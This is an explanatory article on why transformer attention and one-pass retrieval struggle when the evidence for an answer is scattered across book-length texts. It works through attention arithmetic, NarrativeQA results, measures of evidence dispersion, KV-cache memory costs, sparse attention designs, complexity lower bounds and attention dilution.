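# Why attention and one-pass search struggle with evidence scattered across book-length text

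## Attention, and the move from sentences to whole books

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Nearly all large ones are transformers, the design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) present as standard in *Speech and Language Processing*. Transformers rely on attention, an operation that combines information from words that may be far apart. Researchers developed it for translating single sentences, and it works very well at that length. Books are harder because the answer to a question about a plot may depend on a few short passages in different chapters, which the model has to find among a hundred thousand irrelevant words and put together in the right order. Many models can now process a whole novel at once, but Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Context Length* that, at equal text length, models score lower when the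 evidence for an answer is further apart.

### Inside one attention step

Before a transformer can process a text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A novel of 110,000 words comes to roughly 150,000 tokens. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers, and the model revises these vectors in a series of layers. Every layer contains an attention operation, which moves information between tokens, and a small network that reworks each token's vector separately. The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), had six layers for reading a sentence and six for writing its translation, with vectors of 512 numbers. One pass is a single run of the text through the layers, with no written intermediate steps.

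In an attention operation, the model multiplies each token's vector by three tables of numbers learned in training, producing three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. To update a token's vector, the model compares that token's query with the keys of other tokens. The value holds the information that a token contributes to others.

To revise one token, the model takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it can see: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A large dot product means a close match. The model divides each score by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key, and passes the scores through softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Softmax does this by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The result of the whole operation is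 the average of the values under these weights. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as rows of the matrices Q, K and V, Vaswani and colleagues wrote it as one formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The division helps the model train. If the entries of a query and a key are random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so long vectors produce large scores. Softmax then puts almost all the weight on one token, and the signal used to adjust the model during training nearly vanishes.

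When a model that writes from left to right revises "her" in the sentence "Mara lost her key", it sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. This excludes "key" and leaves three tokens. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the key vectors have four entries, so √d_k is 2, and the query of "her" is (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
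|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
| lost | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 4) |
| her | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

The exponentials of 2, 0 and 1 are 7.39, 1 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the weights. The weighted average of the values is 0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 4) + 0.245 × (2, 2) = (3.15, 0.85), which comes mostly from "Mara". After one more learned multiplication, the layer adds this result to the old vector of "her", which then contains information about whose key it was. "Lost" gets 9% of the weight despite its score of zero, because softmax gives some weight to every token the model can attend to.

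This calculation does not include the distance between "Mara" and "her". Word order enters only through a position code, which the original transformer adds to each token's vector at the start. Attention can therefore connect two words at opposite ends of the input in one step, whereas a recurrent network, the older design that processes tokens one after another, needs more steps the farther apart they are. Vaswani and colleagues noted that averaging over many positions blurs the detail of each, so they ran several attention operations, called heads, side by side in every layer, each with its own learned tables. Their model had eight heads per layer with keys of 64 entries. When they inspected the weights, they found that different heads performed different tasks, many of them related to the grammar and meaning of the sentence.

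### What attention fixed in translation

Attention is older than the transformer. Early neural translation systems used one recurrent network to condense the source sentence into a fixed-length vector and another to write the translation from that vector alone. A fifty-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one, and *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) showed that quality fell quickly as sentences grew. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate vector for every source word. Before writing each French word, their system computed softmax weights over all the English words and took the weighted average of their vectors. Trained on sentences of up to 50 words, it scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human translations, while a system without attention trained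 with the same limit scored 17.82. The attention system's quality held up on sentences of 50 words and more, where the other system's dropped steeply. By the end of one test sentence, the system without attention had lost the meaning and translated a doctor's "status as a health care worker at a hospital" as "his state of health".

### Reading end to end, or searching first

Bahdanau and colleagues trained their translation system on pairs of sentences without marking which English word belonged to which French one. The system learned these matches as a by-product of learning to translate. The same idea applies to answering questions about a text, where a system is end-to-end if its makers train it as one system from questions and answers alone, without labels showing where the evidence lies.

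*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) measured how much accuracy a model loses when its training data doesn't mark which sentences support each answer. The test stories were short and artificial: Sam walks into the kitchen, picks up an apple, goes to the bedroom and drops it, and the model must say where the apple is. With 1,000 training questions per task, the average error was 12.6%, against 6.7% for an earlier system, the Memory Network, which had trained with the supporting sentences labeled. With 10,000 questions, the gap narrowed to 4.2% against 3.2%. The new model also attended to the story several times before answering, and each lookup is called a hop. On questions that needed two supporting sentences, the error was 62% with one hop and 15.6% with two. The stories used only 177 different words, and the model's memory held only the latest 50 sentences.

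The alternative is a pipeline in which a search tool picks a few passages that seem to match the question and a separate reader answers from them. The reader's work doesn't grow with the length of the text. But the reader can't recover a passage that the search left out, and if the reader is trained by itself, the search tool doesn't learn from the reader's mistakes.

### NarrativeQA and the full-story task

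The difference between the two approaches really began to matter when Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, tested models with questions about entire books and film scripts. Most earlier tests used short articles, and a system could often answer by finding the one sentence that resembled the question. The team wanted questions that required information from several parts of a document.

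NarrativeQA contains 1,567 stories (the paper's tables add up to 1,572), about half of them out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg and half film scripts. The stories average about 60,000 tokens, and the longest runs to 430,000. Crowd workers wrote 46,765 question-answer pairs using only plot summaries of about 650 tokens each. They were told to imagine an exam for students who had read the full text but not the summary, and the website stopped them from copying. Using summaries kept the work affordable and made questions unlikely to depend on one particular sentence of the story.

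One NarrativeQA question about the script of *Ghostbusters II* is "How is Oscar related to Dana?" He is her son, which the summary states directly but the script only implies. Dana sets the brakes on a baby buggy, and a man named Frank makes faces at nine-month-old Oscar, then tells "Ms. Barrett" that she has a good-looking kid. The words "son" and "related" don't occur in the scene. A reader has to recognise Ms. Barrett as Dana and infer from the compliment that Oscar is her child. Searching for the two names doesn't help much, because main characters appear throughout the script. Kočiský and colleagues found that even people had trouble locating the right passage if they did not already know the story.

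NarrativeQA has two tasks. In the summary task, a system answers questions from a summary about the length of a news article. In the full-story task, it has only the book or script. The paper described the full-story task as "at present intractable for existing neural models out of the box". The usual designs would have had to run a recurrent network over hundreds of thousands of steps or compute attention weights over the entire input, and the paper considered both computationally infeasible.

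So they cut each story into 200-word chunks and compared every chunk with the question, using a score that gives rare words more weight than common ones. They joined the best one to twenty matches in story order and gave them to an existing reading model. The table gives the test scores on ROUGE-L, which measures, on a scale up to 100, how much of a reference answer's wording reappears in order in the system's answer.

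| System | Summary task | Full-story task |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, no text at all | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Search only: the span most like the question | 14.9 | 6.5 |
| Attention Sum Reader, which picks words by attention weight | 22.3 | 14.0 |
| Span predictor, which copies a run of consecutive words | 36.3 | 6.2 |
| The span most like the correct answer | 59.9 | 49.9 |
| A second person's answer, from the summary | 57.0 | 57.0 |

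On the summary task, the better reader got well over half of the human score, but its score dropped sharply on full stories. The other reader, given twenty chunks of text from the story, barely beat a system given only the question. Going from one chunk to twenty raised its score only from 11.9 to 14.0. At ranking the correct answer among the thirty or so answers for the same story, the reader with chunks did slightly worse than the system with no text.

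The row for the closest span shows that the stories usually did contain wording close to the answer, although no real system could find the span this way, because doing so requires the correct answer. The systems failed to get from the question to that wording. The experiment doesn't show how much of this failure came from the search and how much from the readers, though Kočiský and colleagues suspected that the span predictor suffered because questions written from summaries share so few words with the stories. The human score compares one person's answer with another's, both written from the summary rather than the book. It slightly understates people's performance relative to the systems' because it uses one reference answer where the systems had two.

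Kočiský and colleagues concluded from this that attention and similar end-to-end mechanisms could pick out words in a sentence or a small document but did not extend to anything much longer. That was a fair description of models in 2017, though it did not hold as a limit on how much text a model can take in. Progress came first on the short version of the test, which uses summaries. Mihaylov and Frank (2019), in *Discourse-Aware Semantic Self-Attention for Narrative Reading Comprehension*, reached a ROUGE-L of 53.3 on this task, close to the human 57, but did not address the full stories. Angelidis, Frermann and colleagues, in *Book QA*, used the full books and a better search, but only for questions that begin with "who".

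Models can now take in whole books. In *LiteraryQA*, Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) gave seven models complete books from a cleaned version of NarrativeQA, though the ends of some long inputs were cut off to fit the context windows of two of the models. Of the 177 books in the original test set, 8 did not match their summaries, which made the questions about them unanswerable, and many of the remaining questions and answers had errors. People also graded the models' answers, and ROUGE-L's ranking of the seven models had almost no correlation with theirs. ROUGE-L may give a current model's correct answer, such as "Oscar is the baby she is raising", almost no credit because its wording differs from the reference answer.

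That probably doesn't undo the 2017 results. The reading models of that time mostly copied words from the text, which suits overlap scores, and a gap of 14 against 57 is too wide for noisy references to explain. But it does make ROUGE-L a poor guide to models that write in their own words. On other measures, some models now do very well with whole books. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model can supply the quotation missing from a passage of literary criticism. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 62.5% of the time, and human experts 50%. The largest context windows have reached a million tokens, enough for several novels. Researchers still test models on the cleaned NarrativeQA questions, as in *Storyline Trees* (2026), a study of search over long stories.

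### Measuring how the evidence lies in a text

Once the text fits in a model's context window, its length stops being a good measure of how hard a question is. *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) proposes considering scope, which is how much of the text a question needs, and dispersion, which is how difficult that material is to find. Its examples use the Wikipedia article on New York City. Finding the city's population takes one snippet, so both are low. Counting the syllables in the article requires all of it but no searching, so scope is high and dispersion is low. Working out whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy takes at least two snippets from different places. Goldman and colleagues deliberately defined both terms informally so that they would suit many kinds of task.

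Qin and colleagues turned them into numbers for LURCH, a set of 6,550 questions on texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and added a third quantity, reasoning depth. Let L be the length of the text in tokens, S the total number of tokens in the evidence passages, and H the distance from the first token of the first passage to the last token of the last one, both included. Then

Scope = S / L

Dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

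Scope is the share of the text needed to answer the question. Dispersion is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. It is 0 when all the evidence is in one block and 1 when the evidence extends from the start of the text to the end.

A question's depth is the number of steps on the longest path through a diagram of the steps that lead to its answer, with an arrow wherever one step needs the result of another. To say which of the films *Bichunmoo* and *Musa* came out first, a reader must look up two release years and compare them. Neither lookup depends on the other, so both are on the first level. The comparison is on the second, which makes the depth two. Finding the earliest of ten films this way would also have a depth of two.

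An invented example illustrates the three quantities. A detective novel has 150,000 tokens, and three passages of 100 tokens each matter. The novel is long but not unusual, since the 479 public-domain novels and stories collected for *CLIPPER* (2025), a project on checking claims about books, average 90,000 tokens.

- Clue A, at token 12,000: the lodger in room 7 signs as Vale.
- Clue B, at token 70,000: Vale is a name used by Captain Orr's brother.
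- Clue C, at token 140,000: the lodger from room 7 took the case.

The question is "Who took the case?", and the answer is Captain Orr's brother. The evidence is 300 tokens long, so scope is 300 / 150,000, or 0.2%. It runs from token 12,000 to token 140,099, so H is 128,100. Dispersion is (128,100 − 300) / (150,000 − 300) = 127,800 / 149,700, about 0.85. The median scope in LURCH is 0.66%, and the median dispersion among questions with more than one block of evidence is 0.39, so the lodger question needs less text than is typical, spread more widely. If the three clues were in consecutive sentences, dispersion would be zero, but scope and depth would stay the same.

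The depth is three, and the clues have to come in the order C, A, B. Only clue C shares its wording with the question. It gives "room 7", which leads back to clue A near the start of the book. Clue A gives "Vale", which leads forward to clue B. The route through the novel goes from token 140,000 to 12,000 to 70,000, so a reader who starts at the beginning passes clue A long before having any reason to think room 7 matters. Collecting all three clues first and joining them afterwards still takes three levels, because the lookups share the first, joining C to A gives "Vale" at the second, and joining that to B gives the brother at the third.

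Depth is the most subjective of the three measures, because drawing the diagram takes judgement. Qin and colleagues had two AI models draw one for every question. The models agreed on the exact depth in 65.6% of cases and differed by two or more in only 2.8%. Scope and dispersion need no such judgement once the evidence is marked, but for many questions Qin and colleagues widened each piece of evidence to its full paragraph, so their scope figures include some text the answer doesn't need.

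The formula for dispersion is also narrower than the idea behind it. Goldman and colleagues counted evidence as dispersed if it was obscured, for instance by its wording, but the formula uses only position. The evidence for the question about Oscar and Dana is one short scene, so its scope is tiny and its dispersion is zero. By those two measures the question is about as easy as one can be, but the scene is still hard to find for anyone who searches with the words of the question.

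## The cost of comparing every word with every other

Attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A 30-token sentence has 30 × 30 = 900 pairs of tokens, and a 150,000-token novel has 22.5 billion. The novel is 5,000 times as long as the sentence but needs 25 million times as many comparisons. A model that reads from left to right ignores later tokens, which cuts the comparisons by about half for both texts and barely changes the ratio.

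These counts are for one head in one layer. Llama 1 65B, which Meta released in 2023, has 80 layers of 64 heads each, so it would compute about 58 trillion scores to process the novel. Each score is the dot product of two lists of 128 numbers, so computing them all would take 7.4 quadrillion multiplications, and averaging the values would take as many again. The other parts of the model process each token separately, so their computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

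### Computing time and memory

Writing an answer takes much less computation than reading the book. For each new token, the model computes one query per head and compares it with the keys of the 150,000 tokens before it, so the work per token grows in proportion to the length of the text. This requires the keys and values of those earlier tokens, which the model stores in the KV (key-value) cache. It can reuse them because a token never attends to the ones after it, so its keys and values don't change as the text grows.

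Until 2022, the scores took up even more memory than the cache because standard code computed and stored a layer's whole table of scores at once. With 64 heads and 2 bytes per score, the novel's table would take 2.9 TB. For a million tokens, the table and the cache together would need more than 130 TB, according to three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), a company engineering blog post. About 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips have that much memory.

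The table turned out to be unnecessary, because a program can revise a token using only two running totals: the sum of the exponentials of the scores, and the sum of the values multiplied by those exponentials. In the earlier example of "her", the first total is 11.11 and the second is 7.39 × (4, 0) + 1 × (0, 4) + 2.72 × (2, 2) = (35.0, 9.4). Dividing the second by the first gives the same result as before. A program can add to both totals one block of tokens at a time and discard each block's scores after using them. FlashAttention, a method from 2022, works this way. Its results are the same apart from rounding, but it still makes every comparison.

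That leaves the cache, whose size is a simple product:

Memory = tokens × layers × 2 × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 counts the key and the value that each head stores. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers in each key or value, and 2 bytes per number needs 80 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 49 GB for the novel. That is more than half the memory of an 80 GB chip, before counting the model itself, and a company serving many readers needs a separate cache for each text. The table shows how this memory has shrunk, using three.dev's figures for a million tokens and the same designs worked out for the novel.

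| Design | A million tokens | The novel |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B, with the score table in memory | about 130 TB | 3.3 TB |
| Llama 1 65B, cache only | 2.6 TB | 390 GB |
| Llama 2 70B: heads share keys and values | 330 GB | 49 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3: one short list per token | 69 GB | 10 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2: smaller numbers | 47 GB | 7 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash: several tokens per entry | 3.4 GB | 0.5 GB |
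| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: layers share a cache | 0.89 GB | 0.13 GB |

### Smaller entries

Llama 1 stores a separate key and value for each of its 64 heads. Llama 2 70B uses grouped-query attention, in which all 64 heads still compute their own queries, but each group of eight shares one set of keys and values. This cuts the cache to an eighth of its size but loses some variety, since eight heads that could have described a word in eight different ways now share one description.

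Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek used in its V3 model, stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer, and every head works from that list. Whatever doesn't fit in the list is lost. DeepSeek-V3.2 then stored most of these numbers in one byte instead of two, which rounds them more coarsely.

### Fewer entries, and a choice among them

All of these designs keep one entry per token in every layer. DeepSeek's 2026 models keep fewer entries than tokens, and most of their layers use sparse attention, which compares a token with only a small part of the text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of layer that alternate through the model.

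The first kind uses Compressed Sparse Attention, which has four steps:

1. The layer merges every four tokens into one entry, a weighted average with learned weights that also draws on the four tokens before them. The novel's 150,000 tokens become 37,500 entries.
2. A small component called the indexer scores every entry against the current token, using short lists of 4-bit numbers that are cheap to compare.
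3. The layer keeps the 512 entries with the highest scores, or 1,024 in the larger V4-Pro model.
4. It runs ordinary softmax attention on those entries and on the latest 128 tokens, which it leaves unmerged.

For any one token, such a layer in V4-Flash reads about 1.4% of the novel's entries. It loses the fine detail inside each group of four tokens and skips every entry the indexer ranked below the cutoff. In the lodger novel from the previous section, a 100-token clue fills about 25 of the 37,500 entries, and the layer can read it directly only if some of those 25 reach the top 512. The next layer of this kind selects entries separately, so it can still read ones that this layer skipped.

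The second kind, Heavily Compressed Attention, merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. The novel becomes about 1,170 entries, each covering about 94 words. These layers can use the whole novel, but each entry has only 512 numbers to represent about a paragraph, so much of the wording is lost. At a million tokens, the two kinds together need about 2% of the cache of a model with the same settings as in the 49 GB example (8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number).

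*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cuts the cache to a quarter of V4-Flash's, mainly by sharing it between layers. Of the model's 40 layers, the first two attend only to the latest 128 tokens, and only four of the other 38 compute and store keys and values for the whole text. Three of these four merge tokens in pairs and the fourth keeps one entry per token, which makes 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 356 bytes: 256 for 512 four-bit numbers, 32 for their scaling factors and 68 for a short key for the indexer. That comes to 890 bytes per token, or 134 MB for the novel.

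Sharing also means that only eight of the 38 layers select which entries to read, and the other 30 reuse the latest selection. In the second half of the model, the first selecting layer scores the whole text and also builds a pool of at most 16,384 positions, about 11% of the novel. Later layers can choose only from that pool. If a passage is left out of a token's pool, that token can't attend to it directly anywhere in the second half, although other entries may still carry some of its information.

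The savings in computing time are also large. When the text in the window grows 256-fold, from about 4,000 tokens to a million, V4.1-Flash does only a quarter more arithmetic per token written. Some indexers still scan the whole text for every token, so the work of reading a book is still quadratic in principle, but the part that grows this way is now a comparison that takes very little computation.

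The smaller cache's effect on quality is harder to judge. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, the V4.1-Flash base model (the model before its final training) scored 45.2 and V4-Flash scored 44.7, so the smaller cache did no visible harm. But V4.1-Flash also has nearly twice as many parameters and more training data, either of which could have hidden a loss. DeepSeek saw no systematic decline in its own tests, though *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* warns that selection errors may hurt the model in cases those tests didn't cover.

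### How much text fits

DeepSeek's 2026 models have million-token context windows, and DeepSeek also ran its million-token tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In December 2026, a company called Subquadratic announced a model with a four-million-token window, enough for about 27 novels.

Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) gives the company's own test results. At four million tokens, Savant scored 92.6% on RULER, a set of 13 tasks on finding and combining facts in long inputs. It scored 68% on LongBench-V2, with texts of up to two million tokens. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning across several documents, it scored 84.5%, against 84.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 82.2% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5. Subquadratic lists no other model's score at four million tokens for comparison.

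Like DeepSeek's models, Savant selects the tokens it attends to. According to Subquadratic, the work of selecting them also grows only in proportion to the length of the text, whereas DeepSeek's indexers have to scan everything. The timings fit this claim. Savant starts its answer after 10.3 seconds with a million tokens of input and after 45 seconds with four million, which is 4.4 times as long. If quadratic work dominated, it would take about sixteen times as long. Each attention layer does 23 times less arithmetic than standard grouped-query attention at 128,000 tokens and 575 times less at four million.

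### Does exact attention have to take quadratic time?

Sparse attention takes less computation because it computes something other than the softmax formula over all the tokens. It is less obvious whether the formula itself requires quadratic time. For one head with 128 numbers per key, the novel's queries, keys and values total 58 million numbers, and the result has 19 million. The 22.5 billion scores are only an intermediate step. In *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked when a program can get the same result, up to a tiny error, without computing every score.

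A program can answer a query without visiting every key if the keys are very short. Suppose each key is a single number and the query is positive. The largest keys then get nearly all the weight, because softmax shrinks the others exponentially. Sorting the keys puts the largest ones next to each other, so the program can prepare running totals along the sorted list and answer each query from a few of those totals. Keys with several numbers have no single order to sort them in, and the saving shrinks as the keys get longer.

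For keys with d numbers, where d is fixed, Gupta and colleagues found an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as n^(2 − 1/d) for a text of n tokens. It works however sharply the weights are concentrated on a few tokens, while earlier fast methods needed fairly even weights. In November 2026 Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, lowered the exponent to

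2 − 2 / (⌊d/2⌋ + 1)

where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. The last column of the table shows how many times less work this would mean for the novel, if the running time were exactly n to that power.

| Numbers per key (d) | Exponent, Gupta and colleagues | Exponent, Huang and Chen | Saving on 150,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 150,000 times |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.33 | 2,800 times |
| 8 | 1.875 | 1.6 | 120 times |
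| 64 | 1.984 | 1.939 | 2.1 times |
| 128 | 1.992 | 1.969 | 1.4 times |

The heads of the original transformer had 64 numbers per key, and Llama's have 128. At 64, ⌊d/2⌋ is 32 and the exponent is 2 − 2/33, or about 1.94, which at best halves the work on a novel. The running time also includes powers of log n and constants that depend on d. The base-2 logarithm of 150,000 is about 17, so a single factor of log n would already make the algorithm slower than comparing everything. The result matters as theory, but it won't speed up models with heads of the usual size.

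### What the lower bounds assume

The exponent creeps up towards 2 as the keys get longer, and there are reasons to think this is a real barrier. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proved that attention takes quadratic time on the hardest inputs if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is about the problem of setting the yes/no variables in a logical formula so that every clause, such as "A or C", is true. With N variables, there are 2^N settings to try. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm is much faster than trying them all when clauses can be long enough. For any fixed saving in the exponent, such as taking 2^(0.99N) steps, there is a clause length at which no algorithm achieves it.

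The argument about attention starts from another problem, called Orthogonal Vectors. Given two lists of n vectors each, all made of 0s and 1s, the task is to decide whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second never have a 1 in the same position. Checking every pair takes about n² comparisons. The Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis is the conjecture that no algorithm can solve the problem in n^1.99 steps, or n to any other fixed power below 2, when the vectors' length is a large enough multiple of log n.

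An example from *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026), with the variables renamed, shows how the two problems connect. The variables in the formula "(A or C) and (not A or D) and (B or not C)" are split into two halves, with A and B in one and C and D in the other. Each setting of one half becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if that half already makes the clause true and 1 if it doesn't. With A false and B true, the vector is (1, 0, 0), because only the first clause is not yet true. With C true and D false, it is (0, 1, 1). These two vectors never have a 1 in the same place, so together the two settings make every clause true. If C and D are both false instead, their vector is (1, 1, 0). Both vectors then have a 1 in the first place, so the first clause is false.

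A formula with N variables gives two lists of 2^(N/2) vectors each. An algorithm that solved Orthogonal Vectors in n^1.9 steps would therefore solve the formula in about 2^(0.95N) steps, however long its clauses are. That would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, so if that hypothesis is true, the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis is too.

A fast attention algorithm would also solve Orthogonal Vectors quickly. Suppose we flip every 0 and 1 in the second list. The dot product of a vector from the first list with a flipped vector is at most the number of 1s in the first vector, and it reaches that number exactly when the original pair had no 1 in the same place. The task is then to find the largest dot product for each vector in the first list. Huang and Chen showed that one run of attention can do this. They use the first list as queries and the flipped list as both keys and values,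 and multiply the queries by a number large enough that softmax puts nearly all the weight on the keys with the largest dot product (144 is enough for 150,000 keys). The dot product of the output with the original query is then so close to the largest dot product that rounding gives the exact value.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) describes the consequences. For any fixed clause length, the new algorithms count all the solutions of a formula in a number of steps that grows more slowly than 2^(εN) for every positive ε. But they are not known to give a fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors, because the translation turns formulas into vectors, not vectors into formulas. The best algorithm for vectors of length c log n still has an exponent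 that approaches 2 as c grows. The proofs about attention already relied on the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors, so, as Huang and Chen point out, they hold as long as the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis does.

That hypothesis has less support than it had a year ago, because much of the confidence in it came from the hypothesis that was refuted. Another conjecture of the same kind, about finding three numbers that add up to zero, was refuted in the same month. Chukhin provided some independent support by proving that a restricted type of circuit can't do much better than checking every pair, for vectors somewhat longer than the hypothesis needs. Ordinary programs don't have this restriction, so a faster one might still exist. Zhou derived a similar barrier for Orthogonal Vectors from a new hypothesis about formulas whose clauses get longer as the number of variables grows, a case the October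 algorithms don't cover. It is probably still right to expect exact attention to take quadratic time at the usual head sizes, but with less confidence than before.

Even if the barrier is real, models can still process long texts. The proofs concern the hardest inputs, and they rule out a lower power of n but not a smaller constant. They also apply only to methods that reproduce the softmax result. If the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis is true, any method whose computation grows linearly with text length, such as the one Subquadratic describes, must differ from exact attention on some inputs, at least when key length grows with text length. That need not be a defect in a model trained with sparse attention throughout, such as V4.1-Flash, since what matters is whether its answers are good.

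### Fitting a book and using it

The computation and memory required no longer keep a novel out of the context window. A novel's cache in V4.1-Flash takes up less space than many phone apps, and a reader no longer has to split the book just to make it fit, though there may be other reasons to do so.

Being able to process a whole book doesn't ensure that a model finds and combines the right passages. On MRCR, a test of finding the right item in a long input, DeepSeek's V4 models scored about equally well at every length up to 128,000 tokens, a little less than the length of the novel, and visibly worse beyond that. At a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.9. On CorpusQA, whose questions are closer to real use, they scored 62.0% and 71.7%. Sparse selection might even help the model find the right passages by keeping irrelevant text out of the average, but we can't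 tell from these scores whether it does.

A comparison in *DeepSeek-V4* nearly separates the two problems. V4-Flash scored 15.5% on the million-token CorpusQA test when it answered immediately, and 60.5% when it could first write out a long chain of reasoning. The texts fit in the window both times, so more than half of the first run's failures came from how the model used text it had already read.

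## Why the weight on one passage shrinks as the text grows

Softmax attention weights sum to one however long the text is. As the text grows, the added tokens receive part of that total even if they are irrelevant to the question, which leaves less for the passage that holds the answer. Researchers call this attention dilution or attention fading. It may be one reason models fail on text that fits in their context windows. The size of the effect depends on how far the relevant scores exceed the others.

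### The margin a token needs

Suppose that one token in a text of N tokens is relevant, and that its score is D higher than the scores of the other N − 1 tokens, which are all equal. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so we can set the others to 0. Each of them then contributes e⁰ = 1 to the total and the relevant token contributes e^D, so its weight is

e^D / (e^D + N − 1) = 1 / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−D))

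With a margin of D = 5, e^D is about 148. In a 30-token sentence, the relevant token gets 148 / (148 + 29), or 0.84 of the weight. In a 150,000-token novel, it gets 0.001, and the other 99.9% of the head's output is an average of irrelevant text.

The relevant token keeps half the weight when e^D = N − 1, so the margin D must be the natural logarithm of N − 1. That is 3.4 for the sentence and 11.9 for the novel. Each doubling of the text adds 0.69 to the required margin, so going from the novel to a million tokens adds only 1.9.

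Passages are easier to find than single tokens. If all 100 tokens of a clue score 5 above the rest of the novel, together they get 9% of the weight, and a margin of 7.3 would give them half. In a real book, though, the other tokens' scores vary, and a few hundred tokens that score almost as high as the clue can take more weight from it than 100,000 that score far below it.

### Whether training can supply the margin

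Training shapes the queries and keys, so a model could learn to give relevant tokens higher scores, but only up to a limit, as Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors come from a finite set. Each layer then either transforms vectors one by one or averages them, and neither operation can move a vector outside a fixed region, however long the text is. The gap between the highest and lowest scores therefore cannot exceed a fixed value, δ. Under ordinary softmax, no token's weight can then exceed e^δ / N, which goes to zero as N grows.

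The proof doesn't give the length at which the ceiling starts to matter, so the ceiling could be too high to affect any real book. Veličković and colleagues measured the spreads in two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, on about 4,000 tokens of computer code. The average spread across heads was 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. A head with a spread of 5.7 could give one token at most 0.2% of the weight in a novel, even if every other token had the lowest score. But the largest spread was 14.8 in Gemma 2B and 32.7 in Gemma 7B, and a spread of 14.8 could put up to 95% of the weight on one token in a novel. So the ceiling doesn't prevent the sharpest heads from focusing on one token, although the spread overstates how strongly they can do so, since many tokens score well above the minimum.

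Training may also stop before a head becomes as sharp as it could be. Once a head is sharp enough on its training texts, the signal that would push irrelevant scores lower nearly vanishes, which Veličković and colleagues suggest as a reason for the modest spreads in scores. They also trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It focused cleanly on the right item at those sizes, but its weights moved towards uniform as they repeatedly doubled the set size. This suggests that dilution does most damage on texts longer than those in training, and the experiments below support this.

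### How fast the scores must grow

If a fixed margin isn't enough, one fix is to multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text. The weights stay nearly uniform if the factor is too small, but if it is too large, one token gets all the weight and the head stops combining information. Several groups have tried to find the right growth rate and got different answers.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, derived a growth rate for the multiplier that is proportional to log N. In their simplified model, each token's vector serves as its query, key and value, and has a similarity of 1 with itself and of ρ, a number between 0 and 1, with every other token. If the multiplier is γ log N, a token's own score contributes N^γ to the softmax total, and the others together contribute about N × N^(γρ). The two contributions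 are equal when γ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 when ρ = 0.5.

Below that value the weights become uniform as the text grows, so every token receives the same average. The layer adds this average to each token's old vector, which keeps the tokens from becoming identical in a single step, but they still draw closer together. Above the critical value each token attends only to itself and no information moves between tokens. Chen and colleagues found the same two regimes, and a critical multiplier of the same order, when the similarities vary within a range. The model is still a poor representation of a reader searching for a clue, because each token's best match is always itself.

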